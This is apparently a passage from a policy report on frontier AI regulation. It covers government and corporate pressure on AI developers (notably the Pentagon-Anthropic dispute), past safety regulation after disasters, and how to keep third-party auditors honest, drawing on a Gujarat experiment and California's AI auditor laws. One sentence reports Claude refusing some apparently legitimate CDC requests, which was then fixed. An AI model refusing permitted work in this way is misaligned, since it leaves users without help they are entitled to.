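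The researchers left form letters out of their sample because earlier work had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. They also dropped more than 10,000 attachments under two pages, about 80 percent of them from individuals. Even detailed comments often change nothing. The researchers cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

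Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would write many of the rules, so groups that win the vote in Congress could still fail to get the detailed rules they want. Public comments on proposed rules are unlikely to include developers' own test records, so the regulator would need the power to demand them.

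## When does pressure become coercion?

Campaigners and donors mostly try to change minds or votes, but a threat can change what someone does without changing either. Defining coercion as getting someone to act by threatening harm is too broad, because it would include a customer who says "cut your price or I'll go elsewhere", and few people would call that coercion.

To tell pressure from coercion, it helps to ask what the person is threatening to do, whether they have a right to do it, and whether the threat is related to the merits of the demand. A health inspector who tells a restaurant owner to clean his kitchen or close has the power to close the restaurant, and the dirty kitchen is her reason. If she threatens to close it unless he takes down a poster criticizing the mayor, she is using the same power to coerce him, because the demand has nothing to do with hygiene. A neighbor who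 threatens to break the windows unless the owner cleans the kitchen is also coercing him, even though the kitchen should be clean.

### The Supreme Court's test for officials

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books. Although the state had not prosecuted the distributor, the US Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that this was unconstitutional censorship, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

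The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and will soon oversee frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had offered to go easy on unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Such an offer of leniency works as a threat because Lloyd's would fare worse if it refused.

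To decide whether an official's pressure was coercive, judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may still criticize a company and punish real violations. The test protects speech, so a company that officials pressure about something else needs a different legal claim. The same factors are still a good guide to whether that company was free to refuse.

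### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case in AI is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and wrote that most of the facts are undisputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

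On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with it, and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would have little reason to force Anthropic to supply a product it considered too dangerous to use.

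Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

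The Pentagon's concern was real. Michael argued on CNBC in November that the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a model they can't use for weapons is a supply chain risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government also pointed to two episodes. In one, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection.

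A commander has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. The Pentagon could avoid that risk by buying from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. But the risk is a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write advertisements. Lin made a similar point when she first blocked the measures in March, writing that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

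Hegseth and Trump threatened or imposed several different penalties, and they don't all stand or fall together:

| Threat or penalty | Did officials have a right to it? | Did it bear on the contract dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| End the Pentagon's own use of Claude | Yes, and Anthropic accepts this | Yes |
| Keep Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Yes under one statute, according to an appeals court; no under the other, according to Lin | Yes, if the military needs the disputed uses |
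| Make every federal agency stop using Claude | No, according to Lin, because it was retaliation | Hardly: the agencies included a housing regulator |
| Forbid military contractors any business with Anthropic | No, according to Lin, because the statute doesn't allow it | No |
| Force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Untested | It contradicts the claim that Claude was too risky |

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one on September 25 on the order Hegseth had issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, so its decision conflicts with Lin's less than it first appears. But the courts disagree about the motive. Lin found that Hegseth acted largely in response to Anthropic's public criticism of the government, since nobody had raised a supply chain concern before the dispute reached the press. The appeals court's majority concluded that the refusal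 of a contract term had prompted the order and that Anthropic's advocacy had played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The majority may be right about that order, but a refused contract term can't explain a ban on unrelated business. That threat fails all three questions. It targeted most of Anthropic's business with companies that also serve the military, Hegseth had no statutory authority for it, and it had no bearing on how soldiers use Claude. More than a hundred business customers soon contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

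Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

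For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other measures. The appeals ruling could let officials use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose usage limits conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon now have a reason to drop such limits before anyone threatens them.

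### Nvidia's board and the White House accord

Trump's intervention at Nvidia is harder to judge. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after admitting an affair with a woman US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies that she was. On November 17 the board said it did not intend to reinstate him, but five days later it voted unanimously to do so. "And I convinced them," Trump said of the directors, according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*, Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting, but he didn't confirm this.

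No public report describes an explicit threat. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that Trump worried Huang's departure was hurting the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire him. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that, according to Nvidia, officials gave the board information that left it confident Huang's return posed no national security risk. That information was directly relevant to the board's decision, and few people outside the government could have supplied it. The directors also had a commercial motive, since Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent on the news.

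The request is troubling because of the power behind it. Howard Lutnick, one of the officials who helped persuade the board, runs the department that approves Nvidia's chip sales to China. The FBI was also investigating the woman's alleged links to the Chinese government. Even if nobody mentioned export licenses, a director could reasonably wonder whether refusing the president would affect the next one. Trump may also have had a personal interest. He held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia investments at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers run his portfolio and he has no say in it.

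On the public evidence, this was heavy pressure from someone with great power over the company, but nobody has shown that it was coercion. Lau and colleagues report that five Democratic senators have said Americans deserve to know why Trump intervened. Records of what officials told the directors about exports and investigations would do much to settle the question.

The White House accord of September 29 raises a similar doubt. Nobody has reported that Trump threatened the six companies that signed it. But four days earlier the appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's order against Anthropic, one of the six, and the FTC was already investigating AI companies. The signatories also had their own reasons to agree, and Amodei and Altman had already endorsed outside evaluators. The accord is truly voluntary if a company could leave it and still keep its contracts, export licenses and fair treatment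 from regulators. No signatory has publicly tried to leave, so this remains unknown.

### Companies pressing governments and critics

Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The same three questions apply to this accusation. Anthropic threatened only to withhold its product for two uses, which a seller is normally entitled to do, and its reasons concerned what the product could safely do. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. It would be fair to call Anthropic's conduct coercion if it had threatened to switch Claude off during an operation. But the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

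Companies also warn that they may leave places that regulate them. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, Meta held back new models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. In 2025, while OpenAI was negotiating its corporate restructuring with California officials, the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving the state. Altman later said he had assured the attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if he sued.

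A company has the right to leave a market, and legislators need to know if a rule would make staying unprofitable. They can't easily tell an honest warning from a bluff, but the company's accounts can help. If it makes $2 billion a year in a state and the rule would cost it $100 million, leaving would cost 20 times as much as complying, and lawmakers can safely treat a threat to leave as a bluff.

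A company can frighten its critics more easily than it can frighten a government. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigned for California's SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home and that it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode.

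OpenAI had a right to seek evidence for its defense, and a question about Musk's money was relevant to the lawsuit. Messages about a state safety bill were much less relevant. Even a lawful subpoena can punish a group with a handful of employees, because answering it requires lawyers and takes time away from the group's work. OpenAI's intentions are disputed, but it could have asked about Musk's funding without asking about the bill.

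The exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024 were closer to coercion, because employees who criticized the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. That is a weak defense, as Rhode Island's lack of prosecutions was, because a threat can work without being carried out.

### Protest and violence

Campaigners have much less power over a developer than a cabinet secretary does. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. A hunger striker puts only his own health at risk. He can make executives feel guilty, but if they ignore him, they lose nothing they have a right to.

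A blockade is different, because it keeps people out of a building they are entitled to enter. Members of the group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. This is unlawful and mildly coercive. But protesters who act openly and accept arrest do little lasting harm, and the courts can deal with them like any other trespassers.

Threats and violence are matters for criminal law. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. The group, which is committed to nonviolence, said it had cut ties with him and alerted the police. In April 2026 police arrested a man suspected of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Such acts have no bearing on whether developers need regulating, and holding them against lawful campaigners would discredit thousands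 of peaceful people for something a stranger did.

### Would the FRONTIER Act add a lever or limit one?

Opponents of regulation can cite the Pentagon dispute to argue that an administration that tried to cut a developer off from its customers over two contract terms should not also get the power to stop that developer's models. Dean Ball, who has argued against a central AI regulator, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

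Supporters of a statute can reply that officials did all of this without any frontier AI law, and without having to show that a model was about to cause a catastrophe. They used procurement rules against Anthropic, export controls against two of its models, and personal lobbying at Nvidia.

A dishonest Commerce Secretary would not have to use the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Mentioning it in a private call might be enough. If a new model would bring a developer $6.5 billion a year, as in the earlier example, a provisional order lasting 45 days would cost it:

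$6.5 billion × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.8 billion

If the company thinks that refusing some unrelated demand carries a one-in-four chance of such an order, it should be willing to spend up to $200 million to satisfy the secretary. If it could rely on a judge to lift a baseless order within 10 days, that figure would fall to about $45 million, so quick review weakens private threats as well as public orders.

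Whether courts would provide that protection depends on how Congress words the law. The two Anthropic rulings are unusually good evidence of this because they concerned the same company and the same facts but applied different statutes. One statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. The other covers "any person", and the appeals court decided that it requires no hostile intent. The majority also resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority then excused the Pentagon's failure to give the notice the statute required as a harmless error.

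Stated grounds protect a company only if they are narrow, and a right to notice offers little protection if officials can skip giving notice without consequences. In April the appeals court refused to pause the Pentagon's order, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Judges may be even more reluctant to overrule a secretary who says that a catastrophe is imminent.

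The FRONTIER Act's safeguards, such as the written finding and the quick hearing, are better than those in the procurement law. Congress could strengthen them by canceling any order that skips a required step and by telling judges not to resolve doubts in the government's favor. It could also bar the Secretary from treating public criticism or a refused contract term as evidence of risk.

The bill would do little to limit the powers officials already have. Its limit on other federal restrictions applies only to catastrophic risk, but the Pentagon's complaint was about military reliability, which it could raise again. To prevent that, Congress would have to change procurement law, for example by requiring proof of malicious intent before an agency excludes a supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought existing law already required this. She had called Hegseth's decision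 "a spectacular overreach" during oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

An official who wants to bully a developer would probably still use a contract or an export license, because both involve less scrutiny than the emergency power. The emergency power would add some leverage, since it could halt a model everywhere, while the procurement order applies only to Pentagon work. But if the bill left it out, this administration and the next could still pressure developers, and an official facing a real emergency would have no federal law written for the purpose. That official would have to stretch another law, as Lin found Hegseth had done with a law about sabotage.

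## Have rules written after disasters worked, and what protects them from capture?

American safety laws have often followed a disaster or a scandal, with mixed results. Drug approval and nuclear inspection probably made people safer, though both had real drawbacks. Meat inspection helped the biggest packers as well as the public, and the aviation regulator let Boeing do much of its own checking before two fatal crashes. None of these cases was an experiment, so nobody can be sure what would have happened without the rules. The best evidence on how to keep safety checks honest comes from an experiment with factory auditors in India.

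### Meat inspection, 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Sinclair wanted people to care about the workers, but readers worried about their food. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had described, and Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act that June. The act required federal inspectors to examine animals and carcasses and approve the meat before a plant could sell it across state lines.

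The large packers fought the first version of the bill, which would have made them pay for inspections and date their canned meat. Their allies in the House removed both provisions, so taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers gained from federal inspection, because a government stamp reassured foreign buyers and the law held smaller rivals to the same standards. Critics point out that the packers resisted the bill until Congress had changed it to suit them. Both accounts can be true, since a company can fail to stop a law and still benefit from the version that passes.

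It is hard to say how much the law improved health, because nobody kept good national records of food poisoning at the time. Inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which can reveal a diseased animal but not bacteria. The government did not require plants to control bacteria systematically until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers had made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. This supports Dickinson's complaint that early rules lock in early methods.

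### Drug approval, 1938 and 1962

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent that the company had not tested for safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required such tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. The company paid a fine of about $26,000. A drug bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933 passed in 1938, with a new requirement that manufacturers give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a drug.

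Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies around the world. Most American families escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to clear the drug without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver was then pushing a bill aimed largely at high drug prices. When the public learned about thalidomide in 1962, Congress dropped his main price provisions, which the drug companies disliked most, and passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The new requirement had little to do with the disaster, which the 1938 safety rule had mostly kept out of the country.

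Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 drug law, and that the law hurt patients, on balance, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines. His critics reply that the number was already falling and that it fell in other countries too. The law also had large benefits. When the government reviewed 3,443 products introduced before 1962, it found 1,051 (about 31 percent) ineffective.

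The dispute continues because people can easily see the victims of a bad drug that a regulator approved, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know that the regulator delayed it. A frontier AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious about releases.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a very similar fault 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Pennsylvania.

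After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning. That same year, the power companies founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, circulates lessons from accidents and near misses, and gives chief executives confidential grades for their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could ruin them all. He thought this peer pressure worked partly because the NRC had the power to close a plant.

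Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or fewer a year by the end of the 1990s. It is unclear how much the institute contributed, since the NRC's rules and the cost of an idle plant also gave companies reasons to avoid shutdowns. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, after plants passed to owners who had to compete for profits. The new rules added to costs, and critics blame them for making reactors too expensive to build, but power companies had been canceling orders for years before the accident.

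A public regulator that backs up an industry body can also weaken. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to save its owner money.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the case of the 737 MAX, the weak rule came before the disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Under a system it introduced in 2005, manufacturers chose and managed those employees. The industry liked this arrangement, and Congress expanded it in a law signed in October 2018.

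Just over three weeks later, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees doing the FAA's checks reported undue pressure.

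After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers choose to check aircraft designs, and made it illegal to interfere with their work. Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether the reform has worked. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died, and the fault was in assembly, not in the design checks that Congress had reformed.

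Defenders of delegation say that the FAA can't do everything itself. Its acting head said in 2019 that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The strongest criticism of the system is only that someone other than the manufacturer should choose and protect the company engineers who check its planes, which would be much cheaper than replacing them.

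### What worked, and where AI differs

Rules worked best when officials had their own evidence and could act on it. Kelsey could read a company's data, find it inadequate and keep the drug off the market. The nuclear institute could tell executives what other engineers had seen, and the NRC could shut a plant whose managers ignored the problem. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but relied on Boeing for much of its information.

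AI is harder to regulate than drugs or meat, partly because a developer can retrain or replace a model during a review that lasts months, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. A law that prescribes a specific test could go out of date far sooner than meat inspection did. It would be safer for Congress to require evidence about a particular danger and let the regulator update the tests.

The main frontier developers are also few, and they compete for the same customers. When the power companies founded their institute, most had regional monopolies, so a company could share an embarrassing lesson without losing business to the others. AI developers share the fear that one company's accident will bring rules for everyone. But they have more reason to hide details from each other, so a voluntary institute would probably work less well for them.

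The break-ins of 2026 were warnings, much like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and incident reports could spread the lessons. But reports would come too late for a disaster with no smaller incidents before it, such as someone making a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer has to test whether the model can give that help before anyone outside the company can use it, as drug companies test drugs before selling them.

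### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to send its regulator an audit every year. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. As safeguards, the state required auditors to have scientific qualifications, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports.

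These safeguards failed. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees ($850) at a textile plant, the most common type. Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules worked as follows:

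1. The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

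The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might do so. There, about 56 percent of the engineers' readings met the legal limit, but auditors reported that nearly 85 percent did. The gap of 28.8 percentage points measures how often auditors falsely passed a plant. The new system narrowed it by 23.4 points:

23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%

Auditors under the old system seem to have made up readings that put plants within the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Under the new system the auditors' share fell to 39 percent, still well above the 14 percent the engineers found at those plants, so some false reporting continued.

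Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the result.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. Without penalties, honest audits would have reduced pollution much less.

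More government inspections did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the researchers' funder, gives early results from a second experiment, which raised average inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Officials cited plants given extra inspections more than twice as often as the others, but imposed costly penalties on both groups about equally often. The estimated fall in pollution was half as large as in the audit experiment and could have been due to chance.

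Doing the audits properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the repeat readings added $180. Using pollution charges from China and Colombia, Duflo and colleagues valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, more than 12 times the extra cost of the audits. That comparison leaves out what plants spent on cutting pollution, which the researchers could not measure well, and they warn that they can't rule out zero net benefit.

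The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. A high fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. Repeat readings alone would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of a real audit.

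Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. Industry can fund independent audits as long as it doesn't choose the auditor or the price, which answers the common objection that taxpayers would have to fund them.

An engineer can measure smoke again and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk from AI. The method fits simpler questions better, such as whether a test environment was sealed or whether the developer ran the tests it promised. About a third of the Gujarat plants also submitted no audit in a given year, often without punishment, and changing how auditors are chosen cannot fix that.

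Numbers matter too. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year and visited each three times. With a 20 percent chance of a repeat reading after each visit, a fully booked team could expect about nine checks a year. An AI auditor with two clients and one audit of each would often escape entirely:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

In almost two years out of three, nobody would check that auditor's work. With so few developers, a regulator should have a second evaluator repeat part of every audit.

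### Other safeguards and their evidence

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue as the regulator. Other groups could compete for the role, which would make it harder for the company to win over the group that held it.

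Their argument was mostly theoretical, but workplace safety provides some evidence. American law lets a workers' representative accompany a safety inspector, and unions often use this right. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionized workplaces had more inspections and higher fines than similar workplaces without unions. For AI, it is harder to say who should represent the public. Investors in AI companies have funded some of the leading safety groups, and a group that sees a developer's test results would also see the developer's secrets. Congress could require such a group to disclose its donors and pass the same security checks as an auditor.

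A regulator also needs its own experts. Wei and colleagues say government and civil society urgently need to build expertise, because officials who lack it have to rely on companies to explain the technology. They also recommend independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, and more computing power for academic researchers. One expert they interviewed said that third parties sometimes fund government jobs, which lets a company help pay the people who advise lawmakers.

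Industry funding does not always lead to capture. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and patients have received new medicines sooner. But the fees came with deadlines for decisions, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Conditions attached to the money can do more harm than the money itself, so a law that charges AI developers for audits should not let them bargain over how long an audit takes.

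The evidence for limiting moves between regulators and companies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that government lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, on average, been tougher in securities cases, perhaps because winning a hard case impresses employers. A long ban could also keep AI experts out of government. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest stronger ethics reviews, since the officials who check for conflicts of interest often know little about jobs in the AI industry. A ban of about a year on working for a company one has just audited seems a reasonable compromise.

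Expiry dates can keep rules from becoming outdated, but they also give opponents another chance to end a rule, simply by not renewing it. In July 2023 a federal program that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists lapsed because Congress failed to renew it, and officials lost the authority to inspect those plants. The FDA's fees also expire every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal. For frontier AI, Congress could set expiry dates for detailed tests and thresholds but make basic duties, such as incident reporting, permanent.

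Wei and colleagues also recommend watchdogs, independent reviews of new rules, public advocates inside agencies, and disclosure of lobbyists' meetings. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would achieve much. One European expert thought civil society groups most need access before officials write the first draft, when powerful companies can influence how officials define the problem. Many interviewees saw no good remedy for officials who come to share the industry's outlook because they admire its leaders or move in the same circles. The researchers call their recommendations preliminary, and few of these measures are supported by evidence as good as that from Gujarat.

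### Applying the safeguards to AI auditors

California enacted two laws on this subject in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, auditors must register before conducting any audit the law covers. People can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must also avoid financial and business ties that would impair their independence, and they may not punish their employees for whistleblowing.

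Legislators weakened one of the law's protections before passing it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could write a lenient report and start negotiating for a job the day after finishing it. The general rule against conflicts of interest might cover some of these cases, but a fixed waiting period is much easier to enforce.

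The law may also have little effect on frontier developers at first. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2025 draft covered only audits required by a state statute. If the final definition is similar, SB 53 creates no work for these auditors, because it doesn't require audits. California would still have to pay for the system. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version, though auditors' registration fees will cover some of the cost.

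SB 813, the other law, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state agency has until January 1, 2028, to act on selecting and regulating them. The organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as voluntary and says the organizations must be independent of the companies they assess. The final law drops the protection in lawsuits that McNerney first proposed for certified developers, so victims keep their rights, but developers have less reason to take part.

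The agency will consult working groups about standards. These groups and the organizations that hope to do the verifying are obvious places for companies to gain influence. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, as the source of the bill. Fathom's role doesn't make the idea bad, but the state should write the standards with people who won't earn money from them.

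The table compares the reformed Gujarat system with the main arrangements for AI. Some of the AI entries are uncertain because the rules leave details to agencies or contracts.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed price | The regulator can decertify it | The plant and the regulator |
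| AB 1405 auditors | Apparently the client | Apparently the client | The client; the state can remove it from the register | The audited company |
| SB 813 verifiers | The state designates them; developers choose whether to take part | Unclear | The state can probably end the designation | Annual reports go to the agency and legislature |
| FRONTIER Act annual auditors | The developer | The developer | Apparently the developer | Unclear |
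| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer; the government can withdraw the license | Unclear |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer | Largely up to the developer |

The FRONTIER Act's annual auditor is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor before the reform. The bill bans financial ties, but the auditor still needs the developer to hire it again the next year. The verification organizations have a stronger reason to be honest because they can lose their licenses, but only after someone discovers a problem. Repeat checks would find lenient verifiers sooner, before any harm occurred.

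Evaluators who work inside a company learn more than those who visit once a year, but they also get to know the people they are judging. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. He found that examiners stationed at large banks had often been too deferential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better model, in which it stations its own inspectors at each plant and reassigns them after some years. The industry pays most of the agency's costs through fees, but a plant's owner can't choose or remove its inspectors.

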